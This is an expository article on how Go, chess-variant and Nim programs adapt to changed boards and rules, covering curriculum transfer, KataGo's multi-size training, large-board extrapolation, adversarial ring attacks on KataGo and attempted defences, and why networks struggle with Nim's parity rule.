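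Self-play adds another cause, because a policy that is almost certain of its moves produces little evidence about the alternatives. Sokota and colleagues saw this when training Ataraxos. They penalised its policy for differing too much from random play and gradually reduced the penalty during training. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play became too predictable and it lost much of its ability to learn.

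This reserve is low by design at the end of a normal run. By the end of Ataraxos's training, the penalty on its moves had fallen to about 1/24 of its original strength, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, had fallen to 1/20. KataGo's learning rate also dropped to a tenth for the last day and a half. These lower settings help refine a nearly finished player but make it harder for the network to learn a new rule. A developer can raise them again to continue training, but this risks damaging what the network already does well.

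Any of these causes could explain why OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun, or why some networks trained on Diagonal Hex never recovered in standard Hex, but neither experiment tested them separately. Berner and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to continue long training runs without losing final strength.

### Starting on a small Go board

If old weights help mainly at the beginning, a developer could get that benefit by training briefly on an easier game first. Oppenhuis (2025), in *Curriculum Learning in the game of Go*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested this with small networks in the style of AlphaGo Zero. Each network trained for 24 hours on four H100 GPUs. Oppenhuis took networks that had trained for three hours on a 5×5 or 7×7 board and moved them to a larger board in one of two ways:

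- Copying kept every layer that doesn't depend on the size of the board and gave the remaining parts of the policy and value outputs random weights.
- Expansion did the same, but also inserted four new convolutional layers with random weights just before the outputs.

Neither method preserves what the old network computes, so both are closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to surgery. The table shows the percentage of games each network won after different amounts of training on the larger board. The scores at 1 and 3 hours come from one tournament and those at 12 and 24 hours from another, so they can be compared only within each pair of columns. All the networks for a given board size have the same number of layers, except for one larger 7×7 network that is not included here.

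| Board and starting point | 1 hour | 3 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7×7, from scratch | 11 | 49 | 25 | 83 |
| 7×7, copied from 5×5 | 58 | 86 | 39 | 54 |
| 7×7, expanded from 5×5 | 5 | 61 | 35 | 68 |
| 9×9, from scratch | 10 | 16 | 6 | 69 |
| 9×9, copied from 5×5 | 34 | 82 | 40 | 77 |
| 9×9, expanded from 5×5 | 55 | 88 | 38 | 67 |
| 9×9, expanded from 7×7 | 34 | 81 | 38 | 67 |

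After one hour on the 9×9 board, all three transferred networks scored higher than the network trained from scratch did after three hours. On the 7×7 board, the copied network had a similar lead, but the expanded one had none after the first hour. Its new random layers may have scrambled the signals from the old ones. Expanding the network worked well on 9×9, where the random layers made up a smaller share of it.

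Most of the gain had disappeared after 24 hours. On the 7×7 board, the network trained from scratch was clearly ahead. On 9×9, it had caught up with both expanded networks and was only slightly behind the copied one. The three hours of training on the small board also seem to be in addition to the 24, which would give the transferred networks slightly more training.

Oppenhuis suggests that the transferred networks may have got stuck playing moves that suited the small board instead of exploring other strategies. The 5×5 board may also be poor preparation because Black can capture everything with perfect play, which gives White little chance to learn how to win. The komi also changed, from 1.5 on the 5×5 board to 7.5 on the larger ones.

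Luck could also explain much of the result, since Oppenhuis could train each network only once. One larger network, trained from scratch on 7×7, began to resign whenever it played White and learned almost nothing for about half of its training. It recovered only because the program didn't allow resignation in a small share of games. A copied network of the same size trained normally. Training from scratch can therefore fail as well, and a fair comparison needs several runs of each kind.

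In some games, a system can't start learning without an easier version. In Generals.io, a player wins by capturing the opponent's base, which a random player almost never reaches on a full-size map. Straka and colleagues therefore placed the bases 2–6 cells apart at first and increased the distance to 17–28 cells in five stages. In Go, even random games end with a winner, so starting on a small board can speed up learning but isn't necessary.

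### A budget for nine variants

Suppose a developer has a strong chess network and wants systems that play nine variants, as in the study by Tomašev and colleagues. The budget below uses one training run from scratch as its unit.

- Training from scratch costs 1 per variant, or 9 in total.
- Fine-tuning costs a fraction f per variant, or 9f in total. This includes relearning anything lost when the developer replaces layers.
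- Surgery costs 0.5 once, for writing and testing the tools, and 0.21 per variant for further training. The total is about 2.4.

The 0.21 is a rough estimate from OpenAI Five, which used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. Subtracting the compute for Rerun, a single fresh run, leaves 620, or 31 for each of twenty changes. That is 21% of Rerun's compute. Much of that training went into making the system stronger rather than adapting it to changes, so the true figure for a small change could be lower. The 0.5 is only a guess. The budget also assumes that the old network still runs, which isn't guaranteed. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match against DeepNash, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

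If all three methods produce good enough players, fine-tuning needs the least training when 9f is below 2.4, or f is below about 0.27. Above that, surgery needs the least. If surgery isn't possible, fine-tuning needs less training than starting from scratch until f reaches 1.

Failed transfers make training from scratch more attractive. If a share q of the adapted networks are too weak and must be replaced with networks trained from scratch, fine-tuning takes the equivalent of 9(f + q) fresh runs, and it beats training from scratch only when f is below 1 − q. In Diagonal Hex, 13 of 30 fine-tuned networks did badly, which would lower the limit on f from 1 to 0.57. At that failure rate, surgery would take the equivalent of about 6.3 fresh runs. Training from scratch would beat surgery only if about three quarters or more of the adapted networks failed. Finding the failures adds to the total,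 because training a specialist to test against takes as much computation as the fresh run the developer hoped to avoid.

The Leiden results suggest that f depends on how strong the player has to be. On the 9×9 board, one hour of training after a transfer gave better results than three hours from scratch, so f was below a third for a weak player. The transferred network needed more than 12 hours to match the one trained from scratch for 24 hours, so f was above 0.5 at that level. On the 7×7 board, the transferred networks hadn't caught up after 24 hours, which puts f above 1. These networks had to relearn parts of their outputs, so f could be lower for a chess variant with the same board and pieces. If nothing in the network has to change, surgery is the same as fine-tuning, and the 0.5 for tools disappears.

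Engineering costs matter more as training gets cheaper. Excluding the cost of the tools, surgery saves about 7.1 training runs from scratch across the nine variants. If each run cost about $3,000, as the Barrage networks did, the saving would be about $21,000, enough for only a few weeks or months of an engineer's time. If each run cost $3 million, as DeepNash might have, the saving would be about $21 million. Training from scratch may therefore be the cheapest option for small games, even when the old network would transfer well.

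The budget does not account for differences in strength between the resulting players, although OpenAI Five lost almost every game to Rerun. A developer who only wants to find the most interesting variants could adapt the old network to all nine and then train from scratch on the best two, for a total of about 4.4 units instead of 9. However, an adapted network might keep neglecting the newly legal moves, making a promising variant look dull and leading the developer to drop it.

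## Training one network on many boards and rules

A developer who expects the board size or rules to vary can train the network on those variations from the start instead of adapting it later. KataGo is the best-known program trained this way. A single network plays every square board from 9×9 to 19×19, under several versions of the rules and at almost any komi. Wu notes that nearly all major reimplementations of AlphaZero for Go were restricted to one board size and one set of rules. He wanted KataGo to help amateurs analyse their own games, which often include handicap stones and positions that two strong players would never reach.

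### What KataGo trains on

In its 19-day run, KataGo played 4.2 million games against itself. The program chose the conditions of each game at random:

- **Board size.** At first 37.5% of the games were on 19×19, rising to 50% after two days. The rest were on boards from 9×9 to 18×18, with the larger sizes more common.
- **Komi.** In most games, the program drew komi from a bell curve centred on 7 points, with a standard deviation of 1 and limits at 4 and 10. In 5% of games the standard deviation was 10.
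- **Rules.** The program varied the exact form of the ban on repeated positions, and whether players could make suicide moves, which remove the last liberty of their own stones.
- **Handicap.** In 5% of games, Black got extra free moves at the start, up to three on 19×19 and none on 9×9 or 10×10. Nine times out of ten, the program then adjusted komi to make the game fair again.

These proportions gave the smallest boards very little training. The ten sizes below 19×19 appeared in the ratio 1:2:3:…:10, from smallest to largest, so 9×9 got one fifty-fifth of the games on smaller boards, or about 40,000 games in the whole run.

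Wu also tried to keep the training positions varied as the program improved. Each game began with moves sampled directly from the policy without a search, about 14 on average on a 19×19 board. In 5% of games, the program also picked 3 to 10 candidate moves at random early in the game, played the one its network rated highest, and reset komi to make the game fair. The network therefore kept training on openings that neither side would have chosen.

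### How the network tells one game from another

Training on a mix of board sizes and rules helps only if the network's input shows which ones are in use. KataGo's input consists of 18 grids and 10 single numbers. One grid marks the points that are on the board. One of the numbers is komi divided by 15, from the point of view of the player to move, and three others describe the rules on repetition and suicide.

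In the earlier example, Black finishes 5 points ahead on the board. With Black to move, the komi input is −0.5 at a komi of 7.5 and about −0.03 at 0.5, so the network can learn that Black loses in the first case and wins in the second. A small layer converts the ten numbers into one number for each plane and adds it at every point, so komi can affect all later calculations, anywhere on the board.

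Because komi is an input, the network also doesn't need many training games at each value. The usual random draw of komi never goes below 4, so only about 3,000 of the 4.2 million games would have had a komi of exactly 0.5. The network can apply what it learned at other values, because each point of komi changes the score by the same amount whatever the total komi.

#### Adding up territory on boards of different sizes

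The network also has to add up territory over the whole board, which is difficult if its pooling layers supply only averages. Wu's solution was to supply each average in several versions, scaled by the width of the board. For a plane with average m on a board of width b, the layer that feeds the value output computes

m,  m(b − 14)/10  and  m((b − 14)² − 10)/100

where 14 is the middle of the range from 9 to 19. The next layer can multiply these by fixed weights and add the results:

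206 · m + 280 · m(b − 14)/10 + 100 · m((b − 14)² − 10)/100 = b² · m

Since b² is the number of points on the board, the result is the plane's total, which the network can compare directly with komi on any board. The network may not learn exactly these weights, but it no longer has to use one threshold for every board size.

Similar pooling layers in two or three places in the middle of the network carry information across the board in a single step.

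#### Predicting more than the winner

Wu had the network predict the final score and the owner of each point mainly to speed up learning. These predictions probably also help a network that plays many variants, because the owner of a point depends largely on the stones around it. A corner that Black controls on a 13×13 board with a komi of 5 will usually still belong to Black on a larger board with a different komi. The winner may change, but the network can calculate it from the total and the komi.

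The score prediction also helps with the handicap problem, in which every move looks equally lost. KataGo's search doesn't just try to win. It maximises

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

- x is the final score difference from the player's point of view, so sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- x₀ is the score difference that the network expects when the search begins.
- c is a constant that sets the importance of the score. It was 0.4 for most of the run.

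Suppose that White is 10 points behind on a 19×19 board and considers a move that wastes another point. The first term is −1 either way, but the second falls by about 0.013. This affects the search as much as losing 0.7 percentage points of winning chances, compared with only 0.005 in the earlier calculation with SAI's formula. The score term adds or subtracts at most 0.4, and a win is worth 2 more than a loss, so any win is still worth more than any loss.

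### What the range costs in strength

Wu tested KataGo's strength only on 19×19 boards at a komi of 7.5. With 1,600 simulations per move on each side, it won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, although at most half of its training games were on 19×19 boards. Training on many sizes and rules therefore didn't prevent it from reaching superhuman strength on the standard board. The match doesn't show whether the variety weakened its play, because KataGo had many other improvements that ELF OpenGo lacked.

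Wu also removed one component at a time in training runs of about two days. With the same amount of computing, the version without pooling in the main part of the network was 176 Elo points weaker than the full program, and the version without the ownership and score predictions was 190 points weaker. These tests also used only 19×19 boards, so they show that both components speed up learning but not how much they help KataGo play on other board sizes.

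The most relevant experiment appears only in the first version of the paper, from February 2019. Wu trained one network on 19×19 boards alone and compared it with the mixed network, using the same amount of computation for each. The 19×19-only network learned slightly more slowly at first, then became slightly stronger on 19×19, and its lead grew over time. Wu concluded that much of what a network learns applies to several board sizes, since the mixed network kept up well with less than half of its games on 19×19. The run was short, so the mixed network's small loss of strength may not predict the loss after months of training.

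In the same early tests, removing the pooling layers made learning faster at first but slower later. One of Wu's possible explanations is that pooling makes it easy for the network to recognise the board size, which could make it less likely to apply what it learns on small boards to large ones. If so, treating all sizes alike speeds up early learning, but the network has to treat them differently to play well on all of them.

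The loss of strength from training on many sizes is clearer on 9×9. In the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu said that KataGo was very strong on every size in its range but much weaker on 9×9 than programs trained specially for that board. A volunteer effort later produced a 9×9 specialist from KataGo's own weights, using three GPUs to generate games for several months. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes it as much stronger on that board than the main networks. Some of its lead comes from training on positions that the main networks had misjudged, so covering many sizes probably accounts for only part of the gap.

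KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, warns that the 9×9 network will have forgotten how to evaluate other board sizes. It had previously learned many sizes, but it lost that knowledge because its new training games did nothing to preserve it.

### Boards larger than any in training

A network interpolates when it plays a variant that lies between those it trained on, and extrapolates when it plays one outside their range. KataGo needs at most to interpolate in a 13×13 game with a komi of 0.5, even if that exact combination was rare in training. It has to extrapolate in a 21×21 game, which it can attempt because its convolutional network accepts any board size.

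In 2020, Wu released a version of KataGo for boards up to 29×29. He wrote in a forum discussion, *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, that networks trained only on boards from 7×7 to 19×19 "seem to work okay" on these larger boards, although they went badly wrong at sizes of 40 and above. KataGo's release note *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)* predicts better play at 21×21 than at 29×29, and warns that score estimates may be less accurate and that the network may misjudge whether very large groups are alive. KataGo's *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes* (2025) gives a worse assessment, perhaps because people had tried more boards by then. It says that the default networks play "extremely poorly and nonsensically" well above 25×25.

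The release notes include no match results, but a volunteer who calls himself Friday9i posted some in 2025 in another forum thread, *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*. He had continued training KataGo's official networks on boards up to 50×50, using three consumer GPUs for more than a year. He then ran matches of about 400 games against an official network, with 1,000 simulations per move.

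| Board | Lead of the large-board network, in Elo points | Official network's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19×19 | about 25 | 46% |
| 25×25 | about 200 | 24% |
| 29×29 | about 600 | 3% |

The 19×19 result roughly shows how much stronger Friday9i's network was in general, so the official network lost about 175 points by moving to 25×25 and about 575 by moving to 29×29. This evidence is informal because one person trained the network, ran the matches and reported rounded results. His network is also not a pure specialist, since it trained on many sizes. Still, the 29×29 result of 395 wins, 1 draw and 9 losses is too lopsided to be luck.

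The descriptions "okay" and "600 points weaker" are compatible, since a superhuman player could lose that much strength and still be very good. But a human beginner would notice some of the mistakes. Friday9i reports that on boards up to about 30×30, the official networks occasionally passed too early or played pointless moves on the edge. Above 40×40, they needed almost constant supervision to avoid major mistakes.

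The pooling formula may partly explain why size matters so much. With exactly the right weights, it gives the correct total on any board. But if the network has learned 110 instead of 100 for the last weight, and the average lead is 0.05 per point, the error is less than 0.1 points on a 19×19 board, about 1 point on 29×29 and more than 6 on 50×50. Training on boards up to 19×19 would hardly correct such a small error, even though it becomes serious on much larger boards. Nobody has tested whether this happens in KataGo's networks.

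Friday9i was also surprised that the official networks played quite well on a 7×50 board. It has 350 points, slightly fewer than a 19×19 board, and no point is further from an edge than the fourth line. This suggests that the networks struggle with a larger total area or more open space in the middle, rather than with length itself.

A KataGo test network from 2020 is a similar but milder example at smaller sizes. It was trained only on boards up to 15×15, including many rectangular ones. The KataGo project describes it as weak on 19×19 by the standards of Go programs but possibly still very strong compared with human amateurs.

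Friday9i's network retained its skill on the normal board, unlike the 9×9 specialist. About 85% of its training data came from the official run and only 15% from new games on large boards. Mixing in old games is therefore a way to extend a network's range with relatively little new data. After this training, though, the network still made some scoring errors on boards larger than 37×37.

KataGo's May 2026 release note, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, still recommends specially trained networks for 9×9 boards and for boards larger than 19×19. The main training run began switching from convolutional networks to transformers in August 2026, according to KataGo's training site. Friday9i's measurements all come from the older design, so the new networks may extrapolate better or worse.

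### A match with a two-stone handicap

In July 2026, KataGo lost a three-game match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, who received a two-stone handicap in each game. Shin lost the first game and won the other two (The Korea Times, 2026). The match is not evidence that KataGo, a superhuman program, is brittle when the starting position changes.

The main reason is that the handicap was supposed to help Shin. Before the third game, he was estimated to be 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. He won by 11.5 points, so KataGo recovered only about 7 of the more than 18 points it needed. Even a perfect player would lose from that position if the opponent made few enough mistakes.

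The starting position was not new to KataGo either, since one extra free move for Black in Wu's original training run gave the same handicap. The result would show brittleness only if KataGo did much worse than a network trained specially for two-stone games, and nobody has made that comparison. Three games are also very few, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

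The result suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best humans is smaller than many people thought. Some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. Shin, who had spent months studying the program, said afterwards that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Training through self-play could explain this, because KataGo's own network would easily refute some risky moves that might still work against a human. The score term may add to this caution by rewarding White for losing narrowly.

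### Wider ranges of games

KataGo trains on one game with a few adjustable properties. DeepMind trained agents on a much wider range of games in XLand, a simulated 3D world where players move around and handle objects. The agents learned by reinforcement learning without a tree search, so their results are evidence about varied training, not about AlphaGo-style programs as a whole.

The rules of an XLand game combine simple conditions, such as holding a yellow ball or staying out of an opponent's sight. Each agent receives its goal as an input, much as KataGo receives komi. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team reports that the final agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 different worlds, and that each agent took 200 billion steps. The team also reports that 100 million steps of further training take 30 minutes. At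 that speed, 200 billion steps would take about six weeks.

DeepMind tested the agents on games held out of training, including handwritten ones such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward in every computer-generated test task except for a few that were impossible, but an agent can earn some reward while playing badly. DeepMind compared their scores with those of its other agents rather than specialists, so the results don't show how much strength the agents lost by learning so many games. In some of the harder handwritten games, 30 minutes of fine-tuning improved the agents greatly, while training from scratch for the same time achieved very little.

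The successor, AdA, also handles rules it isn't told. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, describes a new version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In many of them, objects change when they touch, and the agent has to discover how by experimenting. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. On 30 handwritten tasks it had never trained on, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players.

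A network that isn't given the komi as an input could work it out if it could remember the results of earlier games played with the same komi. KataGo doesn't need to do this because it receives the komi as an input, but its list of inputs has to be complete. AdA can use its memory to cope with some facts that its designers left out of the input.

Most of this is closer to interpolation than extrapolation. The test games in XLand were new, but they combined the same kinds of objects and conditions as the training games. An agent that has practised thousands of combinations of goals such as holding objects and hiding from opponents may well manage another. A game that depended on something the designers had not included, such as whose turn it was, would be a much harder test.

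The same limit applies to KataGo. Its inputs cover komi, repetition and suicide because Wu expected those to vary. These inputs can't describe the board with joined edges from the earlier example, so KataGo would need new code and probably more training to play on it.

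## Failures when the game has not changed

KataGo has trained more on the standard 19×19 board than on any other size, yet a program that loses to human amateurs beats it on that board in nearly every game. Only the opponent's way of playing is new to KataGo in these matches. If these losses have the same cause as those that follow a rule change, then changing the game is just one way to expose a weakness KataGo already had.

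### A weak player that beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained this program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo from June 2022. The training resembled AlphaZero's, but the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it. When the adversary's search reached one of KataGo's turns, it took the move from KataGo's policy. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position because the program is open source, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

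An untrained adversary would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo. They moved to later versions as the adversary improved, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first adversary's strategy worked only when KataGo used little or no search. It left stones in KataGo's territory that any human would regard as dead, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, such stones count as alive and the empty points around them do not count as KataGo's territory, so the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

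They repeated the training against this patched version and got a much more effective adversary, with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The table shows how often it beat the original, unpatched KataGo. The adversary always used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
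| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations per move. Increasing this to ten million, about 2,400 times as much search, only reduced the adversary's lead from about 620 Elo points to about 160. At that setting, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

In these games, the adversary places a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that form a ring, and the adversary loosely surrounds the ring from outside. The adversary then fills the ring's liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before. Search probably helps little because the ring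 is still standing in most of the continuations it examines, so the network makes the same mistake in those positions.

Humans can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and then played without computer help. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, cites a Financial Times report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program. Pelrine also beat a KataGo bot that had nine handicap stones. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

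Other programs have the same flaw. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These scores are low, but one of the researchers pointed out, in the comments on a 2023 forum post titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that a human who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked player would be a strong professional. He added that he is a weak amateur and can beat the adversary himself. Wu, KataGo's developer, reported in the same comments that he had tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and that all three badly misjudged them.

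### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu also suggested an explanation. Each convolutional layer moves information by only one point, so a simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to pass a running total to its neighbours. In a chain of 20 stones with three liberties, the totals travel along the chain from both ends, and after enough layers every stone has the correct count.

If the same 20 stones form a ring, there is no end where the count would stop. After 40 layers, the totals have gone around the ring twice in each direction. A stone with no liberties of its own would receive 6 from each side, so the network would calculate that the group has 12 liberties instead of 3. A group with 12 liberties is rarely in immediate danger, which would explain why KataGo plays elsewhere.

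Counting correctly on a ring takes a more complicated method, and Wu argued that training put little pressure on the network to learn one. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, but the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

The forum poster doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supported his view, since the errors appear only when there is a large ring. When he edited the positions to break the ring, KataGo judged them correctly, even if the small group was still surrounded and regardless of whether the liberties were inside or outside. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right.

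*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also compares the network's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few of the planes at layer 26 differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same planes. This suggests that the network handles rings in those planes, but it doesn't show how the network counts liberties.

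### Attempts to repair the flaw

Training KataGo on the positions it misjudges protected it from the original adversary, but not from one that was trained further. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

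Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

- **Adding positions.** They attacked two official KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions, from December 2023 and May 2024.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.
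- **A different architecture.** They trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, to test whether convolutional layers cause the problem.

| Defended network | Its simulations per move | Type of attack | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% |
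| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The network can fail to apply this rule even though it trained with the rule and its input marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

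Training on added positions worked well against attacks that KataGo's developers already knew. After they added examples from both attacks on the December 2023 network to the training games, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% against the May 2024 network, and the ring attack's fell from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 GPU-days to turn an older adversary into one that won 75% of games, compared with the roughly 41,500 GPU-days it took to train the KataGo network. The new adversary still relied on a ring, but a larger and more elongated one.

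The nine rounds gave a similar result. With 256 simulations, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, but it lost most of its games to the ninth, which it had not trained on. Two other adversaries, trained without access to the earlier rounds, won 81% and 91% of their games when KataGo used 512 simulations but only about 5% when it used 4,096, so a longer search was a good defence against them. The rounds also seem to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, since it lost 66% of its games against the version from before the defence. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

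The researchers estimate that the transformer reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations per move. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 simulations. The flaw therefore doesn't require convolutional layers. Wu's account of the counting could still be right for KataGo, but something else must produce a similar error in the transformer. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the flaw.

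To a human, all these ring attacks are much the same. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against them almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring, and that someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all.

These results cover KataGo's networks only up to May 2024, when the project began releasing larger networks that Tseng and colleagues did not test. KataGo's move to transformers in August 2026 is unlikely to solve the problem on its own, because the transformer they tested was also vulnerable. However, the larger networks and further training on ring positions may have made attacks harder.

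### Nim, a simple game that is hard to learn

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found a different kind of failure in Nim, a much simpler game. Their study later appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*, according to Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026). In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

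There is an exact rule for winning. Suppose that the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 counters. In binary, with columns for fours, twos and ones, they are:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) |

The player to move can win if any column has an odd number of 1s, as the twos column does here. A winning move leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Of the 12 legal moves, only taking two counters from the heap of 3 does this, since it leaves 1, which is 001 in binary.

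The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap, so a player who faces only even columns must make at least one of them odd. The opponent can always make them all even again by reducing a heap that has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps making the columns even takes the last counter.

Parity, whether a number is odd or even, is difficult for a neural network because getting part of the calculation right does not improve the answer. Suppose there are ten heaps, each with one counter or none, and the player to move wins if the number of counters left is odd. A network that combines nine of the heaps perfectly still predicts the winner no better than chance, because the tenth could change the answer. In Go, it is usually possible to make a reasonable guess about who is winning even with one corner of the board covered, so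 a network can start with a rough evaluation and improve it gradually.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three versions of Nim. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the second added a heap of 11, and the third also added a heap of 13. The program used a recurrent network, which reads the heaps as a sequence, and ran 50 to 100 simulations per move.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value in telling wins from losses |
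| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

The policy also got worse on larger boards, and with seven heaps it was almost as bad as choosing moves at random.

Even with five heaps, the program had partly memorised positions. In the starting position, its policy gave 97.9% to the winning move, taking all nine counters from the largest heap. If the heap of 7 is reduced to 5, the winning move is to take seven of the nine, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. More than four million simulations didn't correct this. The reported shares imply that only about nine simulations went to the winning move. The search had tried that move early on, so the value output for the resulting position was probably wrong.

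With seven heaps, the policy gave all the opening moves similar probabilities, and Zhou and Riis report that the search found none of the three winning moves. (They list one of these as taking seven counters from the heap of 9, but by the rule above it should be three.)

#### How far the result extends

In an impartial game, both players have the same moves available in every position. Chess and Go are not impartial, because each player has their own pieces or stones. Sprague and Grundy proved that every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. Zhou and Riis argue from this that AlphaZero-style programs will have similar trouble with impartial games in general.

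The theorem shows who wins, but not how hard it is for a network to learn this. One-heap Nim, for example, is also an impartial game, and a network only has to learn to take the whole heap. Zhou and Riis trained programs only on Nim and its variants, so their claim about all impartial games is a reasonable conjecture rather than a result. They acknowledge that networks designed to ignore the order of the heaps, or newer versions of AlphaZero's search, might do better.

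### Comparing the explanations

A network may misjudge positions because self-play leaves them out, because the correct rule is hard for it to learn, or because it has learned a concept that works only in common cases. The experiments on rings and Nim help distinguish these explanations.

The ring failures clearly stem partly from gaps in the training data, since large rings are rare in ordinary games. Wu saw dramatic changes in KataGo's evaluations within two months of adding ring positions to its training. Self-play may also hide the flaw, because both sides misjudge rings and so neither is likely to attack one.

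But unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain which positions KataGo gets wrong. Strong players never play like the adversary, so nearly every position late in these games is unusual, yet KataGo doesn't struggle after someone breaks the ring. Wu's edits are the best evidence that KataGo learned a faulty concept of when a group is safe, one that works for most groups but fails on rings.

The defence experiments also suggest that KataGo learned about particular kinds of ring rather than how rings work in general, because it lost again whenever the attacker changed the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. Tan and Motani's program apparently generalised much better after training with the blocked square in only three places, but its opponent didn't search for its weak spots. KataGo might also do well on a random sample of ring positions and still lose to an adversary that looks for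 the worst ones.

Nim is better evidence for a rule that is hard to learn. Zhou and Riis repeated the five-heap training with lookup tables in place of the network, storing a separate policy and value for each position. The table's policy reached 80% accuracy, about twice that of the network. Self-play evidently visited enough of the 3,840 positions to learn good moves, so the network's poor policy can't be due mainly to positions missing from training. The table was no better than the network at predicting who would win, though, so the experiment supports this conclusion only for the policy. It also doesn't show what went wrong with seven heaps, which has 168 times as many positions, so coverage could be a serious problem there.

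In another experiment, Zhou and Riis gave each player their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the program and its input format worked. It is weaker evidence that parity was the obstacle, because always taking one counter is also an extremely simple strategy.

Unlike parity, counting liberties is something a network can learn step by step, because a count that misses one liberty out of ten is still nearly right. The failures on rings and in Nim therefore probably have different causes, although in both cases the network does well on the positions it encounters most often.

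The ring failures also differ from AlphaGo Zero's problem with komi, because a ring is visible on the board. They are more like the problem of adding up territory on boards larger than any in training. In that sense, a changed game and a hostile opponent can expose the same kind of weakness.

### Whether rare positions matter

One could object that these tests are unfair because the attacker chooses positions that almost never occur. Wu said that a notable ring appears in top professional play only once every few years. A commenter on the forum post also stressed that people learned the exploit from a program that had used a large amount of computing, rather than finding it themselves. The post's writer answered that this is no different from using a computer to prepare for a chess match.

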